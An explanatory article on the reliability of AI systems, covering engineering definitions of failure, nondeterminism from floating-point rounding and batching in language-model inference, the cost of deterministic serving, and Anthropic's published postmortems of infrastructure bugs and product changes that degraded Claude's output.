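# Reliability of AI systems: consistent outputs and hidden errors

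## What it means for an AI system to be reliable

Reliability is the ability of a system to do what its users require, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. Engineers developed the idea for physical equipment, began to model software reliability in the same way in the early 1970s, and now apply the idea to artificial intelligence, including the large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants. An AI system can be unreliable because it is inconsistent, giving good and bad answers at different times to the same request under the same conditions. It can also contain hidden errors, working on nearly all inputs but failing on some rare kind that nobody tested. Both problems are hard to rule out in a system that learned its behaviour from data, because engineers did not write the rules it follows and so cannot read through them to find mistakes.

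### The engineering definition

Software engineers express this ability as a probability. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) starts from the American National Standards Institute's definition of reliability as the probability that software runs without failure for a specified period in a specified environment. This probability falls as the period gets longer. If the hours are independent, a system with a 99% chance of getting through one hour has only about a 79% chance of getting through a day. For a service that answers separate requests, a count of requests usually makes more sense than clock time, so the paper defines a language model's reliability as the probability of no failure over a stated number of future tasks, given a stated pattern of use.

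The standards bodies define reliability similarly, but mostly without the probability. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), adopts an international definition, the "ability of an item to perform as required, without failure", again for a given time and under given conditions. NIST is now revising the framework that contains this definition. The international vocabulary standard for AI, ISO/IEC 22989, has a looser one, the "property of consistent intended behaviour and results", which is repeated in a committee outline, ISO/IEC's *Information Technology* (2024). This definition makes consistency explicit, where the engineering definition only implies it, but it can't be tested as it stands because it specifies neither a period nor any conditions. The committee wants to add the missing statistics in a separate document, ISO/IEC's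 *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Reliability assessment of AI systems* (2026), which reached the working-draft stage in May 2026. For now, there is a shared idea of what reliability means but no finished international method for measuring it in an AI system.

### Fault, error and failure

All of these definitions use the word "failure", which engineers distinguish from "error" and "fault", though everyday speech treats the three as synonyms. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) sets out the usual scheme. A failure is an event in which the service that users receive departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of the error, and it stays dormant until something activates it.

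A wrong leap-year rule in a payroll program is a fault, and it can lie dormant for four years. On 29 February the program computes and stores the wrong number of working days, which is the error. The failure occurs when a payslip goes out with the wrong amount. If a check catches the stored figure before then, the error causes no failure. *Critical System Properties* (Rushby, 1993) describes the general case as a sequence of internal states in which a fault becomes active in one state, the damage persists unseen through later states, and the visible behaviour goes wrong only at the end. The place where a failure appears can therefore be a poor guide to where the fault is.

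The scheme also applies to trained models, though less neatly, because a fault in a neural network is spread over a very large set of numbers rather than contained in a line of code. Avižienis and colleagues defined a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error, and in a trained model the cause often remains a hypothesis. The phrase "hidden error" uses "error" more loosely than they do, to mean a mistake that appears only on inputs or under conditions that testing rarely or never covers. In their vocabulary, it begins as a dormant fault, which some feature of the input or the conditions then triggers.

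### Why software that never wears out fails at random

Metal fatigues and capacitors age, but "wear does not occur in software", according to the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Systems and Software Engineering* (2024), the Indian edition of the international software-quality standard. This raises the question of why software reliability would involve probability. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, grant that reliability is in one sense meaningless for software, since a program either matches its specification or does not.

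Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *Software Reliability and Dependability*, explain why software failures seem random to users even though the faults behind them are deterministic. If a program fails once on a particular input, it will fail on that input every time until someone removes the fault. But nobody can predict the order in which users will send inputs, or knows which untried inputs will uncover a fault. Failures therefore occur at irregular times, and we can only give a probability for when the next one will happen.

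This makes reliability depend on the users as well as on the program. Engineers describe use with an operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs a system receives in service. Zhao (2026) explains in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that a deterministic program's probability of failing on the next request is the total probability, under this profile, of all the inputs on which it fails. For example, a spreadsheet program that mishandles dates before 1900 will fail every week for a historian but never for an accountant, though both run the same code.

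The number of bugs in a program is a poor measure of its reliability. Zhao cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure, on average, once in roughly 5,000 years. Removing a hundred such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2. Rare faults still matter when many copies of a program are running. With 5,000 copies, any given 5,000-year fault will cause a failure about once a year.

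Butler and Finelli give the arithmetic for a run of requests. If each request fails with the same probability p, independently of the others, the probability of at least one failure in n requests is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is one in a thousand, a user has about a 10% chance of seeing at least one failure in 100 requests and about a 63% chance in 1,000. Both figures depend on failures being independent, which is a reasonable assumption when every request starts afresh but not when a system carries memory from one task to the next. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues limit their method to fresh sessions for this reason.

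### How a language model produces text

In the classical account, all the randomness comes from outside the program. A language model usually adds some of its own because of how it generates text.

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of one, from a fixed list of many thousands. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token on the list and turns the scores into probabilities. The serving software then picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until the answer is complete. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. If token i has score z_i and the temperature is T, its probability is

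exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over all the tokens on the list. Suppose there were only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1 their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At 0.5 the first token rises to 87% and the last falls below 2%. At zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software simply takes the most probable token every time.

A small difference in which token is chosen can grow, because each token becomes part of the input for the next one. If a model solving an equation writes "subtract" where it might have written "divide", the rest of its solution depends on that choice. Developers often want this variety, for instance in creative writing. Setting the temperature to zero removes the deliberate randomness, but does not always make the answers identical.

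The scores come from the model's parameters, typically billions of numbers. In the first stage of training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts these numbers so that the model gives more probability to the token that comes next in an enormous collection of text. Later stages reward answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. Training therefore corrects the model many times on the kinds of input that are common in its training data. On an input unlike any of these, the model's behaviour is a by-product of what it learned from other inputs, because it was never trained directly on what to do.

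### Two systems with the same score

Since a model may succeed on one run and fail on the next, each input needs a success rate of its own. Write p_x for the per-input success rate: the share of repeated runs on one fixed input x that succeed. For a deterministic program p_x is either 0 or 1. For a language model it can be anything in between. The overall success rate is the average of p_x over the operational profile,

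Σ_x P(x) · p_x

where P(x) is the probability that the next request is x. The failure rate, meaning the probability that one request from real use gets an unacceptable result, is 1 minus this sum.

Two systems can have the same overall success rate of 90% but fail in different ways. System A succeeds 90% of the time on every input (p_x = 0.9 for all x), so it is inconsistent. System B always succeeds on the inputs that make up 90% of use and always fails on the rest, so it is perfectly consistent but has hidden errors.

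The usual test cannot distinguish system A from system B. If testers draw inputs at random from the operational profile and run each one once, every trial has a 90% chance of success with either system, and a larger sample only estimates that rate more precisely. Running each input twice reveals the difference, because B gives the same outcome both times on every input, while A gives one success and one failure on about 18% of them. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of the standard scores for agents, which are language models that use tools over many steps to complete a task. They treat consistency as one of four parts of reliability, along with robustness, predictability and safety.

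The difference matters to users. If someone notices that A has failed, a second attempt will probably work, whereas B will fail again on the same input. A is also equally unreliable for every user, whatever they ask. With B, how often a user sees failures depends on the operational profile. A user whose work falls entirely inside the failing tenth gets no good answers, while most others never see a problem. But B is easier to use once people know which inputs to keep away from it.

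B's errors are fairly easy to find at a rate of 10%, since a hundred random test inputs would turn up about ten. A system with the same pattern that fails on only one request in a million is more worrying. A test on a thousand random inputs would almost certainly find no errors, but a service with 100 million requests a day would produce about a hundred failures daily. Real systems mix the two patterns, with p_x near 1 on most inputs, intermediate on some and near 0 on a few.

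### What counts as the same conditions

Any value of p_x applies only to runs made under the same conditions, and a user controls only some of those conditions. The user chooses the prompt, the temperature and the other settings. Conditions on the provider's side include the number of other requests the server is handling, the hardware, and the versions of the software and the model. Littlewood and Strigini's claim that a program that fails on an input will always fail on it again holds only because they count the program's internal state and the timing as part of the input, and a user of a hosted model can see neither.

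So the distinction between A and B depends partly on what the observer can see. Suppose a fault appears only when a server is very busy. A user would see the same prompt fail now and then for no visible reason, as in System A, while an engineer with complete logs would see it fail every time the trigger is present, as in System B. The user's p_x is an average over all the conditions the user cannot see.

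Model versions need particular attention because they can change without the user doing anything. The ISO/IEC outline describes a company whose product sends requests to the latest version of a commercial language model. Updates have improved the product's results overall, but some changed the form of the model's output and broke the product until developers rewrote their prompts. The outline classes this as a quality matter for the model and a reliability failure for the product built on it. A success rate that the company measured before such an update applies to the earlier system and may not hold for the current one.

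Robustness is a system's ability to keep performing when the input or the surroundings change in ways that should not matter, such as when a prompt is reworded. A system that handles "cancel my subscription" but not "end my plan" lacks robustness, even though it may respond consistently to each phrase.

### Consistently wrong

A consistent model can still be wrong. A model that learned last year's tax rate may give that rate every time anyone asks, which would make it completely consistent on that question, with a p_x of 0. AI researchers normally use "accuracy" to mean the share of correct answers on a fixed set of test questions. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues object that these questions may not resemble what users will ask, and that the score comes with no statement of uncertainty about future use.

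The ISO/IEC outline states that reliability assessment does not determine whether an output is factually correct, fair or safe. Taken literally, this seems too strong, because one of the outline's own examples of a reliability failure is a scheduling assistant that proposes overlapping meetings, which is a wrong answer. A more sensible reading is that reliability means how often a system meets its requirements, whatever they are. A false answer in the right format would then count as a failure if users require correct answers, but as a success if they require only well-formed ones.

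A system can be highly reliable even if the requirement it meets is a bad one. A model that writes a persuasive fraudulent email on every attempt is reliable for the fraudster. Rabanser and colleagues leave the alignment of a system's values outside their study, which seems right, because better consistency would make a system with bad aims more dangerous. Safety is also separate from reliability, because it depends on how much harm a failure does. A system that fails often can be safe if it stops harmlessly each time, and an agent that deletes the wrong database once in ten thousand tasks may meet its reliability target and still be unfit for use.

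## Why identical requests can return different answers

The most obvious reason is that developers build in the variation by setting the temperature above zero, which adds randomness to the output. This randomness is easy to control in principle, because computers generate random numbers with a formula that always produces the same sequence from the same starting number, or seed. According to SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*, a manual page for a widely used open-source serving program, users can attach a seed to each request, so that answers vary between seeds but repeat when a seed is reused.

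Users of commercial models may be unable to set the temperature to zero. OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many developers' models, says in its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* that the model ignores the temperature setting, and it gives the same notice for Claude Opus 4.7.

Even at temperature zero, the same prompt often produces different texts. Computers round their sums, so the order in which a server adds numbers can change the result, and that order depends on what else the server is doing. This variation occurs even when everything works as designed, though bugs in serving software can also change answers.

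### Sums that depend on their order

Computers store most fractional numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and a separate record of scale. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 is 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Even when the machine works correctly, then, (a + b) + c need not equal a + (b + c) in floating-point arithmetic.

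The more numbers a computer adds, the more results it can get by adding them in different orders. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, Horace He took eight numbers whose exact sum is zero, added them in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different answers.

The size of the effect depends on the number format. Language models commonly run in BF16, a 16-bit format accurate to only two or three decimal digits. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In BF16, the result is about 1.0078 if the two small numbers are added first, and exactly 1 if the 1 is added before the second small number. In FP32, a 32-bit format with 16 more bits for the digits, both orders give the same result. FP32 still rounds, but its errors are about 65,000 times smaller.

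### Why the order changes

Language models run mostly on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips with many cores that work at the same time. A common explanation for varying outputs is that each core adds its result to a shared total when it finishes, and the cores finish in a slightly different order each time. Yuan and colleagues describe the mechanism roughly this way.

Thinking Machines Lab argues that parallel computation and rounding don't fully explain why identical requests can return different answers. The lab multiplied the same two large matrices on a GPU 1,000 times and got exactly the same bits every time, although the cores ran in parallel and rounded throughout. An operation called an atomic add does add results in the order they arrive. But the forward pass, which turns the text so far into scores for the next token, usually contains no atomic adds because software libraries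 have efficient ways to combine partial sums in a set order. *LLM-42*, a 2026 system from Microsoft Research, relies on the same observation, and *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026), a study of automatically written GPU programs, also describes atomic adds as uncommon in the forward pass. The forward pass therefore gives identical results when it is given exactly the same work.

A busy server rarely gets the same work twice. To use its GPUs efficiently, it processes many users' requests together in a batch, and requests join and leave the batch as they arrive and finish. The small programs that do the arithmetic on a GPU, called kernels, adapt to the size of the batch. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) gives the example of a GPU with two cores that must add four numbers, a, b, c and d, for a request. If the request is alone, the kernel splits the sum between the cores to keep both busy, and computes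 (a + b) + (c + d). If there are four requests, the kernel gives each core whole requests and adds a + b + c + d from left to right. The same request's sum may therefore round differently depending on how many other requests are in the batch.

The order of addition changes with the batch size, which depends on other people's traffic. Engineers call a kernel batch-invariant if its result for one request does not depend on the other requests in the batch, but most fast kernels are not. Other users' requests affect only how the kernel groups the additions, and their data does not leak into the answer. Thinking Machines Lab points out that servers built on ordinary processors or Google's TPU chips vary for the same reason as those built on GPUs.

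The server would return the same answers if it processed the same full set of requests in the same batches. The batch is therefore one of the hidden conditions that a user's p_x averages over.

The grouping can also change when servers cut long prompts into pieces or reuse stored work from an earlier prompt that began the same way. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) notes that the additions for a 150-token text fall into different groups if the server reads all 150 tokens at once than if it reads 100 and generates the other 50. Batch-invariant kernels are therefore not sufficient, according to *Vosti* (2026), if the scheduler or the store of earlier work gives them different pieces. Results can also differ between GPU generations, which *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) attributes both to the choice of kernel and to undocumented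 differences in how the chips' matrix units round.

### From a rounding difference to a different text

At temperature zero, most rounding differences don't change the output, because the most probable token is usually well ahead of the second most probable. They can change it when two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues show a model in BF16 giving two different answers to the same question. The answers were identical until one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, so the software wrote "know". At the same point, the other run gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the software wrote "have".

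The BF16 format is coarse enough for a rounding error to explain a shift of three percentage points. By the formula for turning scores into probabilities, the ratio of 49.75 to 43.91 corresponds to a difference of 0.125 between the two scores. Neighbouring BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are also 0.125 apart. If the scores were in that range, rounding one of them to the next available number would produce the whole difference.

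After rounding flips a token, the model reads a different text in each run, and this alone makes the runs drift apart. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) measured this by running 350 requests through a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, first one at a time and then as a stream of six requests a second that the server could batch. Among the requests plotted in the paper, the two versions typically agreed for hundreds of tokens, and some agreed for all 512. But once one token differed, the next stretch of agreement was close to zero tokens long for most requests. A flip is rare at any given token, but a long output has many chances for one.

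In the best-known demonstration, Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, at temperature zero, to Qwen3-235B, a large open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. He generated 1,000 tokens each time and got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 runs agreed on the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. At token 103, 992 runs continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Since those 992 runs were still identical, nearly all the variety must have come from later points where the top tokens were almost tied. When he replaced the kernels with batch-invariant ones, whose results don't depend on batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. This is strong evidence for the batch-size explanation, because the replacement kernels still ran in parallel and still rounded.

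Both birthplaces are correct, so a different text is not necessarily a worse one. Xin and colleagues tested how often the difference matters by giving two models the 1,319 school mathematics problems of GSM8K at three levels of server load. With the serving program's standard settings, load alone changed the text of the solution on 790 problems for a Qwen model and 484 for Llama-3.1-70B, but it changed the final answer on only 33 and 16, respectively. Each model's accuracy stayed within about 0.3 percentage points because some answers changed from wrong to right and others from right to wrong. A user who asks one of those 33 questions may get a wrong answer just because the server is busy, and the average score would not show it.

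### Larger effects in reasoning models

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before they answer, are more exposed to this problem because they generate so many tokens. The main study of this is *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Yuan and colleagues presented at the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference. They tested two reasoning models and two ordinary ones, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming problems. They ran each model at temperature zero in 12 configurations, varying the type of GPU (two types), the number of GPUs (two or four) and the batch size (8, 16 or 32).

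The largest effect was on AIME 2024, a competition mathematics test with 30 problems. In BF16, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 configurations. In FP16, a 16-bit format with three more bits of precision, it was 5.74 points, and in FP32 it was zero. The study's abstract reports "up to 9% variation in accuracy", which understates the effect. With a standard deviation that large, the best and worst of the 12 results must be at least 17 points apart, or at least six problems. The model's answers to the same problem also varied in length, with an average standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens.

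On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's accuracy varied by only about 1 point in BF16, even though its text differed between configurations on more than 90% of the problems, compared with 2.2% in FP32. A few changed answers shift the score a lot on a 30-problem test but mostly cancel out on a larger one. The two ordinary models had standard deviations below 2 points on AIME, but Yuan and colleagues limited their answers to 2,048 tokens and allowed the reasoning models 32,768, so answer length probably explains much of the difference between the two groups. All four models were small by current standards.

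The study compared configurations and did not repeat runs within one, so its results are compatible with the batch-size explanation, even though Yuan and colleagues attribute the order of addition to thread scheduling. Its results also mean that someone with the same model, prompt and settings may fail to reproduce a published score just by using four GPUs where the original researchers used two.

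Yuan and colleagues recommend FP32 for anyone who reports a single run at temperature zero. FP32 takes roughly twice the memory and time of BF16, so they also built LayerCast, which stores the model's parameters in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each calculation. LayerCast uses 34% less memory than full FP32 and kept the share of diverging answers below 3.4%. Higher precision makes flips rarer but doesn't rule them out, because the order of addition still changes. For anyone who can do many runs, Yuan and colleagues suggest sampling above temperature zero and averaging the scores. With 64 sampled runs per problem, the reasoning model's average AIME score varied by only about 0.4 points between BF16 configurations. Averaging stabilizes the score without making individual answers any less variable.

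### Models that choose among experts

Many large models are mixtures of experts. In each of many layers, a small component called a router scores a set of subnetworks, the experts, and sends each token only to the few with the highest scores. Near-ties can therefore matter inside the model as well as at its output. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes a training system, gives the example of a token that goes to experts 2 and 7 in one program but, after a small numerical difference, to experts 2 and 8 in another. Such a switch can happen independently at every layer and for every token, and it can magnify a tiny numerical difference because a different subnetwork then processes the token.

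In some designs, other users' requests affect the output more directly. An expert may have a limit on how many tokens it can take from one batch, and *DiFR* (2025) notes that which experts process a token can then depend on what else is in the batch. Batch-invariant kernels cannot fix this, because the result would depend on the other requests even with exact arithmetic. Xin and colleagues find a similar dependence in some models that use 8-bit numbers, where the software scales the numbers according to the largest value in the whole batch. Their method works only if each output mathematically depends on its own request alone.

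The evidence does not clearly show how much routing adds to the variation users see. In the GSM8K test, load changed more texts for the Qwen model, a mixture of experts, than for Llama-3.1-70B, which has no experts, but the two models differ in many other ways. When Xin and colleagues compared the exact bits of the outputs under 26 changes of batch and caching, the Llama model's outputs changed in nine cases, against five for the mixture of experts. Routing alone does not prevent exact repetition, since the model that gave 1,000 identical texts about Feynman was also a mixture of experts.

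### Making the order of addition fixed

To make a model batch-invariant, engineers have to keep the order of addition constant in every operation that sums many numbers. Thinking Machines Lab identifies three such operations.

Normalisation rescales the list of numbers that represents a token, using the sum of their squares. The simplest fix is to give each token's whole list to one core, whatever the batch size. This leaves some cores idle when there are few requests, but the operation is quick anyway.

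Matrix multiplication accounts for most of the arithmetic. Standard libraries choose a kernel based on the size of the matrices, and may split each sum across several cores when the batch is small. Using the same kernel configuration for every size removes this variation. In He's test, this was about 20% slower than NVIDIA's own library, with the largest slowdowns at very small batch sizes.

Attention, the operation that combines information from all the earlier tokens, is the hardest to repair. For a long text, one core would take too long to compute the sum, so the software has to split it. The usual method divides the text evenly into enough pieces to keep the cores busy. It might split a text of 1,000 tokens into four pieces of 250, or into two of 500 under a different load, which would change the order of addition. He's kernel keeps the size of the pieces constant and lets their number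 vary. If the size is 256, a text of 1,000 tokens always splits into three pieces of 256 and one of 232. The software must also arrange stored and new tokens in the same layout before it starts, so that the boundaries fall in the same places however much of the text it has already processed.

### What it costs

In He's first test, a server with one GPU took 26 seconds to generate 1,000 short texts with standard settings. With batch-invariant kernels it took 55 seconds, or 42 after an improvement to the attention kernel. Later that month, LMSYS, the group behind SGLang, reported in *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) that with SGLang's two faster attention kernels, deterministic mode was on average 34% slower than normal mode. Across 50 trials with prompts that shared a beginning, normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs, while deterministic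 mode always produced one. LMSYS still recommended deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

The slowdown can be much larger under other conditions. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests in one batch. Only one needed a repeatable answer, but the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and output fell from 931 tokens a second to 415. Zhao and colleagues measured losses of up to 74% on larger models.

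Several groups have therefore looked for ways to keep the fast kernels. Gond and colleagues generate tokens in the usual way, then recompute them a few dozen at a time in a batch of fixed shape and discard any that don't match. More than half of the requests needed no correction, and only requests that require determinism need the extra computation. Zhao and colleagues rely on the fact that most kernels give the same result when the total batch size stays the same. Their system processes each prompt separately, then fills every later batch up to a fixed size with dummy entries. It processed 15% to 324% more tokens per second than batch-invariant kernels, but it is wasteful on a quiet server, where most of the entries are dummies.

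*Detent*, published in November 2026, reports the fastest results so far. Xin and colleagues found that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that the variation comes from the software's rules for switching between them. Their system fixes the few values those rules depend on, and tunes them in advance for the expected traffic. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard settings, while the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM, another widely used serving program, took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. The largest gaps come partly from tests in which requests arrived faster than the deterministic modes could handle them. At loads they could sustain, these modes still took 2.0 to 2.3 times as long as *Detent* in the two cases reported. With settings tuned for a different kind of traffic, *Detent* could take about four times as long as with the right ones.

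Large developers can also write their own kernels. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it made its V4 models batch-invariant throughout training and use, with minimal loss of speed. Its engineers wrote two attention kernels, one for full GPUs and one for partly filled ones, that add numbers in the same order. So the slowdowns of 2025 seem to come mostly from unoptimised kernels, and are a poor guide to how much determinism has to slow a model down.

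Support in public software has widened too. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes the feature as beta, but the feature now supports GPUs from NVIDIA, AMD and Intel. An earlier version of the page required NVIDIA's H-series or B-series chips. Tested models include mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3. Operators using vLLM or SGLang have to switch the feature on, and customers of a hosted model have to rely on the provider to do so.

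Zhao and colleagues guarantee identical outputs only for the same hardware, software version, number format and number of GPUs. According to *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, ordinary batch-invariant kernels give different outputs when the number of GPUs changes. Newer kernels can remove that dependence by combining all the partial sums, within and between GPUs, in one fixed pattern.

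### What a repeatable answer is good for

Repeatability is most clearly useful in debugging. An engineer can rerun a request that produced a bad answer and study the failure, which might otherwise never reappear. Repeatability also lets an outside auditor check that a provider ran the model it claims to have run.

The other established use is in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model generates answers, a program scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Generation and training usually run on separate software with different kernels, which assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens, so the algorithm in effect learns from the output of a slightly different model. In one of He's runs, this mismatch made the scores collapse partway through training. Xin and colleagues saw the same in a small reasoning model, whose success rate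 on AIME 2024 fell from 29.2% to 8.5%, while a run with exactly matching arithmetic stayed stable. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* also reports higher scores with matching arithmetic, though training took 2.4 times as long.

He's training run was also stable without exact matching when it used a standard statistical correction for the mismatch. For mixtures of experts, *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) proposes recording which experts each token used during generation and reusing them in training, without making the rest of the arithmetic identical.

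Determinism does much less for someone who just wants a correct answer. A model's output at temperature zero is one draw from the texts it might have produced, and a deterministic server repeats that draw. If a question has a p_x of 0.7 because traffic tips a near-tie one way or the other, fixing the order of addition changes p_x to either 1 or 0, depending on how an engineer happened to arrange the sums. Over many questions the gains and losses should roughly cancel, and they did in the GSM8K test, where SGLang's deterministic mode scored 93.6% with the Qwen model and its standard mode scored between 93.7% and 94.0%.

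Determinism therefore turns intermittent failures, as in System A, into failures that recur on particular inputs, as in System B. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) opposes deterministic inference altogether, arguing that variability is essential to how these models work. That seems too sweeping, since an operator can use seeds to get varied answers and still reproduce each one. But the paper is right that a single repeatable answer does not show how close the model came to giving a different one.

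Determinism also doesn't keep a model's output stable when the input changes slightly, because it guarantees the same output only for identical requests. Adding a comma to a prompt makes it a different request and usually shifts the scores by more than rounding does, so it can still change which of two nearly tied options the model picks.

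## Faults in software and hardware that appear only under some conditions

Rounding can change a model's answers even when every part of the system works correctly. Bugs and defective chips can do much more harm, also without changing the model's parameters. A request passes through software that assembles the prompt, software that chooses a server, and a chip running instructions that a compiler produced from the model's code. A fault in any of these may appear only under certain conditions, such as a particular batch size or a session left idle for an hour.

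### Three bugs at Anthropic in 2025

The most detailed public account of such faults is Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*. It describes three separate, overlapping bugs that caused Claude, the company's family of models, to give some users worse answers than usual in August and early September 2025. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs, each with its own optimised software, and aims for the same quality on all of them.

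From 5 August, the first bug misrouted about 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for a forthcoming version, which could take in a million tokens at once. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, and unintentionally sent many more short requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

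These failures were concentrated on some users, because a conversation that had reached a wrong server tended to stay there. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message sent to a wrong server. The rate also varied by cloud platform, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's and staying below 0.0004% on Google's.

The second bug came from a faulty configuration that Anthropic deployed to its TPU servers on 25 August. The configuration caused a speed optimisation to occasionally give high probabilities to tokens that should almost never appear. Some people who asked a question in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer, and others got code with obvious syntax errors. The bug affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for four days and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when engineers reversed the change.

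### How the most probable token disappeared

The third bug did roughly the opposite and could remove the best token from consideration. When Claude generates text, the software normally samples from only the most probable tokens, taking just enough for their combined probability to reach a threshold such as 0.99. This requires sorting the tokens by probability, which is complicated because the calculations run on several chips.

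In December 2024, engineers noticed that the TPU servers occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. The cause was a mixture of number formats. The model computed probabilities in 16-bit BF16, but the TPU's vector processor works natively with 32-bit numbers, so the compiler, XLA, converted some operations to 32 bits to save time. As a result, different operations could identify different tokens as the most probable when they should have identified the same one.

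A simplified example shows how this can remove a token. Suppose one operation works in 32 bits and computes the highest probability as 0.5017. A second operation keeps only tokens with at least that probability, but it reads the probabilities in BF16, which rounds 0.5017 to 0.5. The software then discards the most probable token because its rounded probability is below the cutoff set by its unrounded one.

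The engineers added a workaround for the temperature-zero case. In August 2025 they deployed a rewrite of the sampling code that fixed the mismatch in precision, and they removed the workaround because they believed they had solved the root cause. But the workaround had also been accidentally hiding a second fault. To find the most probable tokens quickly, the software used an approximate version of top-k, an operation that picks out the k largest values in a list. The approximation was supposed to make mistakes only among the least probable tokens, where they hardly matter, but with certain batch sizes and model configurations it returned completely wrong results.

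The bug was hard to study because its behaviour changed depending on which operations ran before and after it, and even on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic does not explain why, but one likely reason is that a compiler optimises neighbouring operations together, so adding code to inspect a value can change the compiled instructions. To a user, the bug would have looked like the inconsistency of System A, since the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

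Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change for that model on 4 September. It reversed the change for Opus 3 on 12 September, after user reports consistent with the bug. Engineers never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there too as a precaution. They also found that exact top-k was no longer as slow as it had been, and switched to it.

### Why tests and trial releases missed the bugs

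Before a change reaches everyone, Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, checks some outputs by hand and releases the change to a small "canary" group. The company says its evaluations were too noisy and did not detect the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

Sending a small share of requests to the wrong servers may barely change a model's test score. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, about four questions in a 500-question test will go to the wrong servers. Even if the model got all four wrong because of the bug, its score would fall by less than one percentage point. For a model that answers about 90% of questions correctly, chance alone typically moves the score on a test of that size by more than a point.

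A canary release can miss a fault that appears only at an unusual batch size, or one that becomes serious only when something else changes. The load-balancing change of 29 August was harmful only because the routing bug already existed, and engineers did not immediately connect the change with the complaints that followed.

Users began reporting problems in early August, but the reports at first looked like the usual variation in feedback, and Anthropic did not start investigating until late in the month. The three bugs caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the reports did not point to a single cause. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. Anthropic closed the incident on 17 September, six weeks after the first bug appeared, according to its public log, *Model output quality* (2025).

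Many users suspected deliberate cost-cutting, and Anthropic replied that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load. That is a statement about intent, but the compiler bug did make quality depend on batch size, which depends on load.

Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working from broken versions of its software, and said it would run quality checks continuously on its production servers. It also added a pre-deployment test for unexpected characters, and planned better tools for investigating users' reports without weakening privacy.

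### Changes to the product around a model

Seven months later Anthropic had a similar episode with different causes. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints from March and April 2026 to three changes in the products built around the model. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping Product Changes* (2026) notes that the changes did not affect the model's weights (parameters).

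On 4 March, Anthropic deliberately lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because the model sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. In earlier tests, medium effort had slightly reduced intelligence and greatly shortened waits on most tasks. Anthropic explained the change in the product, but most users kept the new default, and many complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic reversed the decision on 7 April. It had known about the drop in intelligence from the tests but misjudged how much users would mind it.

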